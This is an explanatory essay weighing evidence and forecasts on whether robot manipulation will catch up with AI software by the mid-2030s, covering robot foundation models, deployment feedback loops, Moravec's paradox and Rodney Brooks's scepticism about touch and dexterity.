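# Will robotics catch up with software within a decade? Evidence and forecasts

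## What it would mean for robotics to catch up

Robotics is the branch of engineering that builds machines which sense their surroundings and act on them physically. It only partly overlaps with artificial intelligence (AI). *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) places early robot vacuum cleaners outside AI and ChatGPT outside robotics. The overlap has grown recently because engineers now train robots with methods that first succeeded on text and images.

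Those methods have so far done much more for software than for robots. The usual measure of how well AI systems do software work is the time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, computes from over a hundred software tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the time a human expert would need for tasks that a system is predicted to complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. The best systems now have time horizons of many hours.

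Robots are nowhere near that. Their most impressive demonstrations involve jobs that take a person several minutes at most, according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Human workers also do longer jobs, such as rebuilding car engines and assembling kitchen cabinets. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a list of 15 manual challenges, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, such as opening doors, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Three and a half months later the start-up Physical Intelligence announced that its robots had done ten of them, a pace Holson called "wild". The robots succeeded 52% of the time, and on almost every task they took four to ten times as long as a person.

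### How a robot picks up a cup

A robot has sensors that measure its surroundings and its own position, a control system that turns those measurements into commands, and actuators, mostly motors, that produce the movement. For example, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper, one camera at the wrist and another overhead might be given the instruction "pick up the cup".

The cameras supply images, and a sensor in each joint measures its angle. In many current systems, the images and the instruction go into a vision-language-action model, a neural network that the AI company Anthropic describes as mapping them directly to arm motions. The model outputs numbers that specify how far to move the hand in each direction, how much to turn it, and how wide to open the fingers. A second, simpler controller converts these into a target angle for every joint and sends current to the motors. Electric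 motors spin fast but produce little torque, so most joints also contain a reducer, a precision gearbox that lowers the speed and raises the torque.

The robot then corrects its movement on two levels. If the shoulder sags below its target under the arm's own weight, the joint sensor registers the error and the controller raises the current. Meanwhile, the cameras take new images and the model computes new movements from them. If a finger nudges the cup two centimetres to the left, the next command is based on the cup's new position. The cycle repeats many times a second until the robot has lifted the cup.

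Roboticists divide physical skill into locomotion (moving the robot's own body) and manipulation (handling objects). Locomotion has improved greatly. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, well under the human world record. But when a robot runs or dances, as Brian Machado of the start-up Bracket Bot told Understanding AI, "the floor doesn't do anything." Most of the difficulty is in manipulation, because objects react when the robot touches them. A pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently to the same squeeze, and nobody has a general way to model how. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, cited picking up a Coke can as a task that looks simple but is very difficult.

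A person picking up the can would also feel it. Physical Intelligence's robots have no force sensing and work from vision alone, Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. He had assumed that turning a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but cameras were sufficient with enough video demonstrations.

### Scripts, demonstrations, and trial and error

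The cup-lifting arm is an autonomous robot because it perceives, selects a movement and acts without a person in control. By contrast, the large majority of deployed industrial robots follow scripted or teleoperated routines, according to *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research institute Epoch AI. A scripted arm can weld the same joint on thousands of car frames because an engineer has fixed both the arm's movement and the frame's position.

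Scripts fail when something happens that they don't cover. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave an example in a passage extracted on biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* page, in which a program also sends a robot to fetch a cup. If the robot finds the door closed and cannot open it, it keeps knocking until somebody comes. Moravec added that many robots of the time behaved this way.

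Teleoperation avoids the problem by having a person operate the robot remotely. It can also make a robot look far more capable than its software is. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a company event in October 2024, hidden human operators were very probably controlling them.

Teleoperation also provides training data. In imitation learning, a person repeatedly steers the robot through a task, and engineers train a model to reproduce the recorded actions. The unit of data is the episode, a full record of the robot's sensor readings and actions during one attempt. Physical Intelligence used 176 successful episodes, about eight hours of data, to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out.

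In reinforcement learning, a robot learns from a score instead of from demonstrations. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) illustrates this with a robot that is making beef Stroganoff and can chop with its right hand or its left. Each option has a weight, a number for how desirable it is. When the robot bangs its elbow on a cabinet, a "pain" routine lowers the weight of whatever it has just done; completing a task efficiently raises it. After enough collisions, the robot chops with the other hand. Present-day systems adjust the numbers inside a neural network rather than the weights on a short list of options, but they also make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Trial and error is slow and breaks things, so engineers run much of it in simulation. Skills that worked in the simulator often work less well on the physical machine, a problem called the sim-to-real gap.

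A robot foundation model is a neural network that engineers train on data from many tasks or robots, then adapt to a particular job. The vision-language-action model in the cup example is one kind. Other companies start from models that generate video, or from simulations of many robot bodies. All of them are betting that broad training works better than training from scratch for each task.

The bet succeeds fully only if robots achieve transfer, meaning that they can cope with objects, places or tasks absent from their training data, with little or no retraining. A warehouse robot made by the Chinese company Galbot shows limited transfer. It takes boxes of medicine off a shelf, but Galbot has to train it on each new item the warehouse stocks. The company says this takes five minutes, which is tolerable in a pharmacy warehouse but would be maddening in a kitchen. Pete Florence, who runs the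 start-up Generalist, described a harder case to Understanding AI, in which a robot that has practised putting a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip is handed a backpack with buckles. A child would manage this, but it is unclear whether any current robot would.

### General-purpose does not mean humanoid

A general-purpose robot can do many different jobs, whatever its shape. Much of the public discussion equates it with a humanoid, which mimics the human form but may do only a few jobs. The battery maker CATL, for example, has humanoids that do the narrow job of inserting connectors into battery packs. Moravec's "universal robot" of 1991, by contrast, was to clean bathrooms, cook, weed lawns and tune car engines. He expected it to have two or more arms and to roll on wheels, because legs used too much power.

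The argument for human-shaped robots is that people have built stairs, door handles and worktops to fit the human body. But according to Stanford University, other robots handle materials and do repetitive assembly more effectively, and copying the full range of human movement adds cost and complexity without guaranteeing better work. Wheeled robots also stay upright when the power fails, though ordinary wheels can't climb stairs. The comparison with software depends on the range of work a robot can do and how well it does it. A factory full of humanoids that each do one task would therefore be weaker evidence of catching up than a single two-armed robot on wheels that does many tasks well.

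### Moravec's paradox

The usual explanation for why robots lag behind software goes back to Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage quoted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he wrote that programmers could fairly easily bring computers up to an adult's level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He was thinking of work in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The best of these robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

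Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has organised large parts of the brain for these tasks. Abstract thought is perhaps a hundred thousand years old. People are bad at it in absolute terms, but don't notice because until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with. On this view, folding a shirt seems easy only because the brain does the difficult part unconsciously.

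Moravec also compared the retina's circuitry with computer-vision programs that do similar work, and estimated that matching a retina takes a billion computations a second and matching a whole brain takes ten trillion. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. Computing power had been growing a thousandfold every twenty years. At that pace, closing a millionfold deficit would take forty years, until about 2031. Hardware is ahead of this schedule, since a single modern graphics chip exceeds ten trillion operations a second. Computing power cannot have been the only shortage, because robots still drop things.

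It is unclear how much Moravec's paradox can predict. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in his essay in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody has ever tested it and that it arises from selection. Countless tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and no researcher bothers to discuss them. Countless others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or picking hit songs, and few serious researchers work on them. If both groups are left out, the remaining tasks will fit the paradox whether or not it holds for tasks in general. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, is less critical. He thinks that difficulty for people correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI, and that the evolutionary explanation captures something important but is inadequate, because basic communication skills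 are also evolutionarily old.

Narayanan's best evidence is computer vision, which was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012. The main scientific ideas behind that breakthrough dated largely from the 1980s, before Moravec's book came out. Anyone who relied on the paradox in 2011 to forecast slow progress in vision would have been badly wrong.

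This seems right about prediction. It does not remove the present disparity, and progress in robotics may be slow for reasons unrelated to evolution, such as scarce data or fragile hands. But the paradox gives neither a date nor a rate of improvement. Vision stayed hard for decades and then improved within a few years, so a long record of difficulty is poor evidence that manipulation will stay hard through the 2030s.

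### Four meanings of catching up

"Catching up" has at least four meanings, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether robotics will have caught up by 2036.

One is improving at the same rate. Another is reaching the same level relative to people, so that robots match skilled manual workers as closely as software matches skilled office workers. These come apart easily. Imagine a software system that completes eight-hour tasks half the time and a robot that completes four-minute tasks half the time, and let both horizons double every six months. (The figures are invented.)

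| Time from start | Software horizon | Robot horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 hours | 4 minutes | 120 to 1 |
| 1 year | 32 hours | 16 minutes | 120 to 1 |
| 2 years | 128 hours | 64 minutes | 120 to 1 |
| 3 years | 512 hours | 4 hours 16 minutes | 120 to 1 |

The software and the robot improve at the same rate throughout. After three years, the software handles projects that would take a person about three months of full-time work, while the robot handles tasks that would take a person half a working day. The ratio between these times is unchanged, but the difference in hours is much larger than at the start.

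The same example illustrates a third meaning, trailing software by a fixed number of years. The robot's four-minute horizon needs just under seven doublings to grow 120-fold, so the robot reaches the software's starting point after about three and a half years and stays that far behind as long as the two rates remain equal. Robots could still become very capable with a fixed lag, provided that software keeps improving. If the robot's horizon doubled only once a year, the lag would begin at almost seven years and lengthen by a year every year.

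Real lags are harder to measure because the two fields share few milestones. Rivière and Denain identify one, the point at which adapting a broadly pretrained model overtakes training a new model for each task. Language modelling passed it during the 2010s. They see early evidence that robot manipulation is passing it now, which would put manipulation at least six years behind on that measure. One shared milestone cannot establish that the lag is constant.

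The last meaning is a comparable economic effect, which can arrive before equal skill or long after it. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but a robot can work 20 hours a day. That amounts to nearly seven hours of human work at a third of human speed, or two hours at a tenth. So a clumsy robot may pay for itself if it is cheap and rarely needs human help. Conversely, more skilled robots may have little economic effect. Some observers think factories have already given the repetitive work to fixed machines and the thinking to people, leaving few jobs that better robot hands could take over. Others expect cheaper, more flexible robots to reach small firms that could never justify a custom assembly line. Even a technology that plainly works can spread slowly, as electric power did when it took 40 years to replace steam in factories.

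## The case for a rapid transition

Optimists expect robots to improve for the same reasons that language models did. In their view, robot control has become a problem of training rather than programming, and a robot trained on many tasks learns each new one more easily. More data and computing power then improve every skill at once. Once robots are useful enough to sell, they collect data as they work, which developers use to train better models. Better robots sell in larger numbers, which makes each one cheaper to build and brings in more customers.

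### Why training changes the problem

Engineers have to write a new script for every job, but they can use one method to train robots to handle shirts, boxes and coffee machines. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Hausman and his colleague Tobi Springenberg argue that a lack of intelligence, not hardware, has held robots back. Teleoperation partly supports this, because if a person can steer a robot through a job, its body must be good enough for that job. Understanding AI drew this conclusion about Tesla's drink-serving Optimus robots.

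Sergey Levine, another co-founder of Physical Intelligence and a professor at Berkeley, thinks recent AI helps robots mainly by giving them prior knowledge. He explained this view to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a September 2025 interview, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Physical Intelligence builds on Gemma, which Google released openly. A robot that starts from such a model can already recognise a cup and guess what a "slippery floor" sign implies, so it doesn't need demonstrations to learn these things. Prior knowledge also makes reinforcement learning practical. Without it, a robot could attempt laundry for months without folding one shirt, and would never get a score it could learn from.

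Levine also expects broadly trained robots to combine skills in new ways. He compares this to a language model writing a recipe in the phonetic alphabet, even though dictionaries use that alphabet almost exclusively for single words. Physical Intelligence's laundry robot once picked up two shirts by accident and threw the second back in the bin when it got in the way. When a shopping bag tipped over, the robot stood it up again. Nobody had deliberately collected data for either situation, though Levine acknowledged that the training data probably included someone picking up a bag. If robots can combine skills like this, they can do far more tasks than developers demonstrate. Physical Intelligence describes π0.7, its April 2026 model, as a "step-change in generalization".

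The next step in the argument is that companies can buy progress by paying for more training data. Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that a model's error in predicting a robot's next action falls predictably as training data grows, so the company can estimate how much more data it needs to reach a given level of performance. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports a figure of about one hour of robot data per task for the successor model. Understanding AI reported that in August 2026 the company claimed one human demonstration was enough, and that its rival Skild AI soon claimed the same for tasks of up to ten minutes.

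A robot that predicts its next movement better can't necessarily finish a job. Levine thought that more of the same data would take a robot from ten tasks to a hundred, but that making the robot fast and dependable might take different data, and he did not yet fully know what kind. Generalist also concedes that GEN-1 cannot do everything and that some tasks need success rates above 99%, according to The Robot Report.

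### What a working robot sends back

The most important part of the argument is the deployment feedback loop, which Levine calls a flywheel. Nobody knows how much data a general-purpose robot needs, so Levine prefers to ask how much it takes before robots can do useful work and gather the rest themselves.

A robot that folds clothes in a launderette can collect training data as it works. Each garment it folds adds an episode, along with a picture of the finished pile. When the robot gets stuck, a remote worker takes over, and the robot records those movements too. A person nearby can also teach it in words. While developing its April 2025 model, π0.5, Physical Intelligence found that an already competent robot could learn from spoken instructions such as "put the cup in the sink", without anyone steering its arms.

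Failures may be more useful for training than successes. The thousandth good fold looks much like the previous 999, whereas a dropped sleeve reveals a fabric or a grip that the model handles badly. Imitation learning data contains few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because skilled demonstrators rarely make them. When a robot trained on that data makes a small error, it ends up in a position that no demonstration covered and makes a larger one. If a remote worker steps in at that point, the correction provides the missing example.

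Levine thinks robots have an advantage over chatbots. A badly folded shirt is obvious and easy to refold, but a person who receives a wrong answer may never find out. Anyone working beside the robot also has a strong incentive to help it succeed.

However, failures become scarce as robots improve. Suppose, for illustration, a robot packs 3,000 orders a day. At a 96% success rate, it fails 120 times a day. At 99.9%, it fails three times, so a developer needs 40 robots to collect the same 120 failures. The fleet has to keep growing to produce as many informative failures as before, so the loop depends heavily on sales.

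The best evidence that data from deployed robots can improve their models comes from two customers of Physical Intelligence (2026). Weave Robotics' robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra's pack online orders in American warehouses. Each company compared two versions of the same model, both fine-tuned for its job, but only one of which had also been pretrained on the company's data. At Weave, adding the data cut missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times remote workers had to step in. At Ultra, it increased the number of items packed per hour. Ultra now uses its remote workers' corrections to train the next model.

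The customers wrote these accounts for their supplier's website, so they had reason to choose flattering results. The comparison is also too narrow for the argument. Weave's laundry data improved the model's performance on Weave's own laundry tasks, but a general-purpose robot needs laundry data to improve its packing and cooking too, and neither customer tested whether it does.

The loop can't start until somebody is willing to pay for the robot, but the robot doesn't have to be fully autonomous. One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a whole shift at 96.4% autonomy. If Ultra measures autonomy as Weave does, by share of time, a person controlled the robot for about 17 minutes in eight hours. One remote worker could in theory look after 27 of these robots, though fewer in practice, because several will sometimes get stuck at once. While the robot packs the customer's orders, the developer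 collects corrections that it would otherwise have paid people to produce.

The model's developer also needs permission to use that data. Sacra's company profile *Physical Intelligence* notes that releasing open models does not automatically give the company a right to the data its customers record. Since October 2026, the company's newest product has let outside developers in a test programme upload robot data, adapt a model, run it on their own machines and examine its failures to decide what to record next.

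### Cheaper robots

Forecasters who predict a rapid transition expect falling robot prices to speed it up. Levine told Patel that the research robot he used in 2014 cost $400,000, that the arms he later bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000, and that each arm at Physical Intelligence costs about $3,000. Starting from the 2014 robot overstates the fall, because that robot, the PR2, was a complete machine with two arms and a wheeled base, but the later fall from one arm to another is still tenfold. In Bessemer Venture Partners' *Bessemer Predicts* (2026), Mike Winn, who runs the drone-software company DroneDeploy, says that ground robots for construction sites cost $100,000 a few years ago and now cost under $15,000.

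Larger production runs explain some of this, and better software should lower costs further. A scripted factory arm needs precise, expensive parts, but a robot that watches its own hand through a cheap camera can correct for an imprecise joint. Levine added that robots, unlike phones, could eventually help build more of themselves. He admitted that this is "a little circular", because somebody has to start the process.

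### Who expects it, and when

Most people who make this case have invested money or their careers in robotics. Besides Levine's interview, statements with dates come from Bessemer's predictions, the founders and investors interviewed in *What the robotics industry will look like in 10 years* (Sraders, 2025), and Elon Musk's announcements, collected in Tesla Mag's *Optimus*.

| Speaker | Date | Prediction | Stake | Source |
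|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Levine | September 2025 | Robots run households autonomously by 2030 (median) | Co-founder of Physical Intelligence | Patel |
| David Reger | July 2025 | Robots do any task a human can by 2035 | Chief executive of Neura Robotics | Sraders |
| Benjamin Erhart | July 2025 | His son, then seven, stops emptying the dishwasher at 17 | Investor in Neura Robotics | Sraders |
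| Jeremy Levine | April 2026 | 100,000 times as many robots in 10 to 20 years | Partner at Bessemer, which invests in robotics | Bessemer Venture Partners |
| Elon Musk | October 2026 | Optimus reaches outside customers around the end of 2027 | Chief executive of Tesla | Tesla Mag |

Sergey Levine gave his date reluctantly, first offering "single-digit" years, on condition that researchers solve some open problems and are "a bit lucky", and settling on five only when Patel pressed him. Patel inferred that robots could then do most blue-collar work. Levine did not endorse this, and said he was not prepared to estimate what share of physical labour robots could do. He expected people and robots to work together for some time, with the robots' responsibilities growing from making coffee to running a coffee shop.

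The Bessemer figure is hard to take literally. The world has several million industrial robots, and 100,000 times as many would be dozens per person.

Musk's date is the earliest, and it has already slipped. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that Musk blamed the delay on hands and durability as well as AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that intelligence is the only real bottleneck. In December, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) gave a similar date for mass production.

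All of these speakers gain if customers and investors believe them. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence was negotiating to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of about $20 billion, more than three times its valuation eleven months earlier. This incentive is a good reason to discount their dates, although they are also some of the people who know the machines best. Insiders also disagree less than they seem to. Philipp Wu, a robotics founder whom Bessemer quotes for a cautious view, says general-purpose robots are "five-plus years out". Counting from April 2026, that means 2031 or later, which is compatible with a median of 2030 if both estimates are uncertain by a few years.

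### Has the loop started?

The most serious objection is that the loop has not yet started at any scale. Physical Intelligence released its first general model in October 2024 and had no revenue two years later (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*). The company said that "Real-world robotic applications are not easy." Firms that have paying customers run small fleets. In February 2026, Ultra was working towards hundreds of deployments, and the start-up Dyna Robotics hopes to have hundreds of robots at work by mid-2027.

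Dyna's work also shows why robots may learn little from early sales. Its machines can fold almost 1,600 napkins a day for the restaurant chain Din Tai Fung, according to Inc. Russia. Because napkins are all alike, data from folding a million of them may do little to help a robot make a bed. Levine acknowledges that developers can get a robot to market sooner by giving it a narrower job. But narrower jobs produce more repetitive data, so the robots that are easiest to sell today may provide the least useful data for improving robots.

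Patel also pointed out that companies have deployed language models very widely without creating an obvious feedback loop in which the models learn every job from their users. Levine replied that a slower version of this loop already exists, because developers study how their models behave in use and improve them. He thought an automated version was close, and that it would be slightly easier with robots because their mistakes are so visible.

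Patel also asked why robots would not repeat the history of self-driving cars, which Google began developing in 2009 and which took well over a decade to reach real use. Levine replied partly that machine perception was poor in 2009 and is much better now. He also thinks that household robots, unlike cars, can learn on the job. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised, even though dishes break, but would never let the same child drive. The argument is fair for dishes but weaker for robots that work with hot pans or frail people, and Levine concedes that some manipulation is safety-critical.

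Optimists can reply to doubts about scale that any growing feedback loop looks small at first. In September 2025, Levine hoped that a robot would do useful work for real customers within one or two years, and Weave and Ultra had arguably met that standard by February 2026. Investors can also pay for data until customers do. They put a record $97.3 billion into robotics and related AI companies in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Crunchbase figures cited by Inc. Russia. Skild is betting that commercial deployment will produce better data than research alone, according to an article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC.

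This reply is reasonable in late 2026, but it will not hold indefinitely. Bessemer itself does not expect models general enough to work without heavy customisation until 2028 or later. If fleets still number in the hundreds at the end of 2028, or if each new job still needs its own large dataset, Levine's median of 2030 will look far too early.

### What the case depends on

A rapid transition requires all of the following claims to be true, or nearly true:

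1. Robots mainly lack better software, and their hands and motors are good enough already or soon will be.
2. Skills learned on one job transfer to others, so that developers do not need to demonstrate every task.
3. More data and computing power keep improving success on real jobs, including the last few percentage points of reliability.
4. Customers will pay for robots that still need occasional human help.
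5. Developers can use the data from those robots, and it is varied enough to improve performance on other jobs.
6. Manufacturers can build robots in large numbers at falling prices without making them less durable.
7. Customers can put a new robot to work without months of engineering at each site.

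## The case for a slow transition

A rapid transition needs all seven of those claims to hold, so a sceptic has to refute only one. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disputes the claim that more data will keep making robots more skilful, because he thinks developers are recording the wrong data. Other sceptics accept that the new training methods work but still expect a slow transition, because a useful robot must also be safe, durable, affordable and able to finish long jobs.

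Some robotics executives also doubt that the transition will be fast. Marc Theermann, the chief strategy officer of Boston Dynamics, said in Longreads' *Kicking Robots* (2025) that he was not sure the company believed in humanoids in the home "in the foreseeable future". According to an August 2026 headline on Fortune's *Home robots* page, the head of a company known for backflipping robots thinks a "ChatGPT moment" is still years away.

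### What hands feel and cameras miss

Brooks has worked on robots since the 1970s, and his companies made the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it bothers when humanoids will soon take over. He set out his argument in September 2025 in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*.

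He begins with the successes that optimists hope to repeat. Neural networks learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text, but in each case engineers first put the raw signal into a suitable form. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands with techniques from telephone engineering. Image networks have a structure, inspired by studies of cat and monkey brains, that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Touch has no equivalent, and nobody has developed a technology to record it and replay it elsewhere, as people have long done with sounds and images.

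Brooks thinks this matters because hands sense so much. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation, which helps a person feel shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Muscles and tendons also sense stretch and force.

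His most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

Video leaves most of this information out. A hand closed around a steel bolt looks the same whether it grips lightly or hard, and its finger joints sit at almost the same angles. A model trained on such recordings can learn where the fingers went, but it gets no measurement of how hard they pressed. In 2025, Tesla and the humanoid maker Figure both announced plans to train robots on videos of people doing everyday tasks, and Brooks expects those plans to fail.

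Teleoperation captures little more. Brooks quotes Holson's list of its weaknesses: operators have no good standard way to feel forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and get no sense of touch. Holson guessed from videos that the robots were precise to within one to three centimetres, which is enough to fold a towel.

Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Developers usually train a policy, a rule that maps what the sensors register now directly to what the robot does next. People, he thinks, sometimes follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He does not claim to know how a robot could learn this, but he points to a promising experiment at MIT, where researchers attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove. The wearer moves the robot's fingers and feels some of the force on the finger joints, while the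 sensors record each contact. Such work is at an early stage, however, and Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations.

He therefore expects no profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity until after September 2035. By about 2040, he predicts, there will be plenty of robots that people call humanoid, but they will look like neither today's models nor human beings. They will roll on wheels and have one, two or three arms. Many will have two-fingered grippers or suction cups, and some will have eyes in their hands.

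In that forecast, Brooks is more pessimistic about humanoids than about robotics in general. Robots on wheels could do a great deal of physical work even if every company that builds walking robots failed. But he expects different machines for specialised jobs, and none of them would be a general-purpose robot.

### Can robots manage without touch?

Brooks used Holson's 15 challenges to show how far robots were from human dexterity. Physical Intelligence's robots have since done ten of them with simple grippers and no force sensing. The robots learned by teleoperation, so their success does not show that training on Tesla's and Figure's videos will be enough, but it is evidence that touch is not strictly necessary. Brooks had told a reader of his essay that he was not arguing about speed, and that robots trained by current approaches would be unable to learn the tasks at all, which was wrong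 for these ten.

The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that touch makes manipulation fast and dependable. Physical Intelligence's robots failed often and were usually at least four times slower than a person, and the woman with numb fingertips was also about four times slower than usual. The similarity may be a coincidence, since robots are also slow for other reasons, but it is what one would expect if Brooks is right.

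The match videos may exaggerate how much people need touch. In a comment on Brooks's essay, a manipulation researcher who signed as "Oliver" pointed out that the woman in the videos had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find another way. Oliver thought that with practice she would have become about as good as before. His or her group has built soft robot hands that handle objects for long periods without any sensing, because the material yields to the object's shape. Even so, Oliver agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion about humanoids.

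Teleoperation is further evidence that robots can manage without a human sense of touch. In a 2017 seminar announcement on Robohub, the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa observed that human operators manipulate objects remarkably well with the same hardware that fails under software control. However, operators who can't feel an object still have a lifetime's experience of how such objects feel, which robots lack.

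Brooks admits that researchers had expected machines to need experience of the world before they could use language well, and that models trained only on text turned out not to need it. This precedent complicates his argument, because robots may not need touch either. He responds with tasks that people do entirely by feel, such as finding the right object in an inside pocket of a bag. A robot could sometimes use a camera in its hand or empty the bag onto a table, but a company that sells it as a direct replacement for a human worker can't rely on such workarounds everywhere.

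Other roboticists are divided. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* reports that the essay caused a furore and that the researcher Chris Paxton disagreed with it. But in It Can Think's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, Paxton wrote that although useful home humanoids seemed to be on the horizon, there was still a "substantial gap" between what their makers planned to show and what they had shown.

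### Six hurdles

Even if cameras prove sufficient, manipulation is only one requirement. Understanding AI argues that robots also need transfer, the ability to do long tasks, safety, durability and a low enough cost. It predicts that all this will take many years and perhaps decades.

With enough effort, companies can already train a robot to do one job well, but conventional automation has taken over most of the individual jobs that would justify the effort. Robots therefore have to transfer their skills to new jobs, and there has been progress on this. At a trade show in March 2026, Generalist's robot put a phone into its box and took it out again, and the company said it had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. This impressed roboticists because a change of lighting alone used to make many demonstrations fail.

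A robot with broad skills may still be unable to finish a long job. If it completes each one-minute step 99% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it will finish an hour-long job only 55% of the time. It must also remember what it has done. Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes by compressing its earlier observations into text. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, is not worried, because he expects general-purpose AI companies to handle long-term planning while robotics companies concentrate on skills that last five to ten minutes. Understanding AI doubts that planning and physical skills can be separated so neatly, because people often change their plans when they learn something halfway through a step.

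A walking robot can fall over when its motors lose power, however good its software is. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-sized one. Larger humanoids are more dangerous because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass. Its limbs need about eight times the energy to make the same balancing movements, and they still carry that energy if the robot falls. Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures for this reason, but it plans to let them work near people by having them slow down or stop when someone approaches.

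Measures that make a robot safer can also make it less useful. Many manufacturers now build light humanoids, but in a January 2026 passage quoted by New Savanna (2026), Brooks objects that these can't carry much or physically support an elderly person. Elder care is one of the main arguments for building humanoids.

Durability problems can appear long after a demonstration has succeeded. After working normally for thousands of steps, some of Agility's robots began to fall over when they crouched. Engineers found that a circuit board in the leg had gradually bent, so crouching disconnected a cable and standing up reconnected it.

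Finally, a cheap robot may be expensive to put to work. The purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost. More general models should reduce the cost of each new installation, but engineers will then have to work out why a neural network fails, which can be difficult.

### Is this 2015 again?

In a 2026 essay quoted by Understanding AI, Brown University roboticist Stefanie Tellex and her co-blogger David Watkins write that learning for robotic manipulation now "feels like it felt in 2015 in self-driving cars". That year, the head of Google's self-driving car project said he was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The project's successor, Waymo, now runs robotaxis in 11 cities.

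Tellex and Watkins also write that there is "a real breakthrough." Folding a shirt, for example, seemed almost impossible for a robot five years ago and is now mundane, according to Understanding AI. But a long wait can still follow a breakthrough, as it did with self-driving cars, which could already drive themselves much of the time in 2015.

Tellex and Watkins (2026) express their uncertainty more clearly in another essay from June, *Why Robotics Is a Pre-Paradigm Field*. They write that most leading companies are betting on pretraining a vision-language-action model on internet images and text, fine-tuning it on teleoperation data, and then using reinforcement learning to close the remaining gap. This approach "might be the paradigm", they write, or it might be "dephlogisticated air", Joseph Priestley's name for oxygen, which he isolated in 1774 but explained using a false theory of burning.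 Companies could likewise have made a real discovery but be wrong about where it leads.

If robotics is now where self-driving was in 2015 and advances at the same pace, it would reach self-driving's current state in about 2037, doing dependable commercial work in a limited number of places. That would not be a failure, but it would fall well short of catching up with software. However, one technology's history is weak evidence of how another will develop. Levine responds to the comparison by arguing that household robots can learn on the job, which is a further reason to expect faster progress.

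### Do the delays add up?

Different teams can work on the hurdles at the same time, so the wait may be shorter than a long list suggests. If each of the six had an even chance of taking five years or ten, independently of the others, tackling them one after another would take 45 years on average. Tackling them all at once would take ten years at most. But it would take five years only if all six went quickly, and the chance of that is 1 in 64. Otherwise it would take the full ten, because the transition can't finish before the slowest part does.

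In practice, the hurdles are linked. Better models could improve manipulation, transfer and performance on long tasks together, which supports the optimists' case. But engineers can find faults like the one in Agility's robots only after many machines have worked for a long time, so some durability work has to follow the work on skills.

Companies can also avoid some hurdles. Wheels greatly reduce the danger of falling, an enclosure keeps people away, and a narrow job needs little transfer. An essay in McCormick's newsletter Not Boring argues that robotics will advance as robots handle gradually more varied work, without depending on a single breakthrough. This seems the most likely path. It would produce useful robots well before any machine clears all six hurdles, but it would not quickly produce one that can replace a person in most manual jobs.

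Understanding AI's recent survey found that robots are still far from human performance on fairly simple tasks. Optimists think robotics is already overcoming its hurdles. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports Generalist's claim that its model has reached "production-level success rates" on a broad range of skills. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* argued that developers had dozens of approaches they could pursue in parallel, and that robots could reach human speed and 90% general reliability by the end of 2026. With less than three months left, the survey's findings make that look very unlikely.

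### What would prove the sceptics wrong

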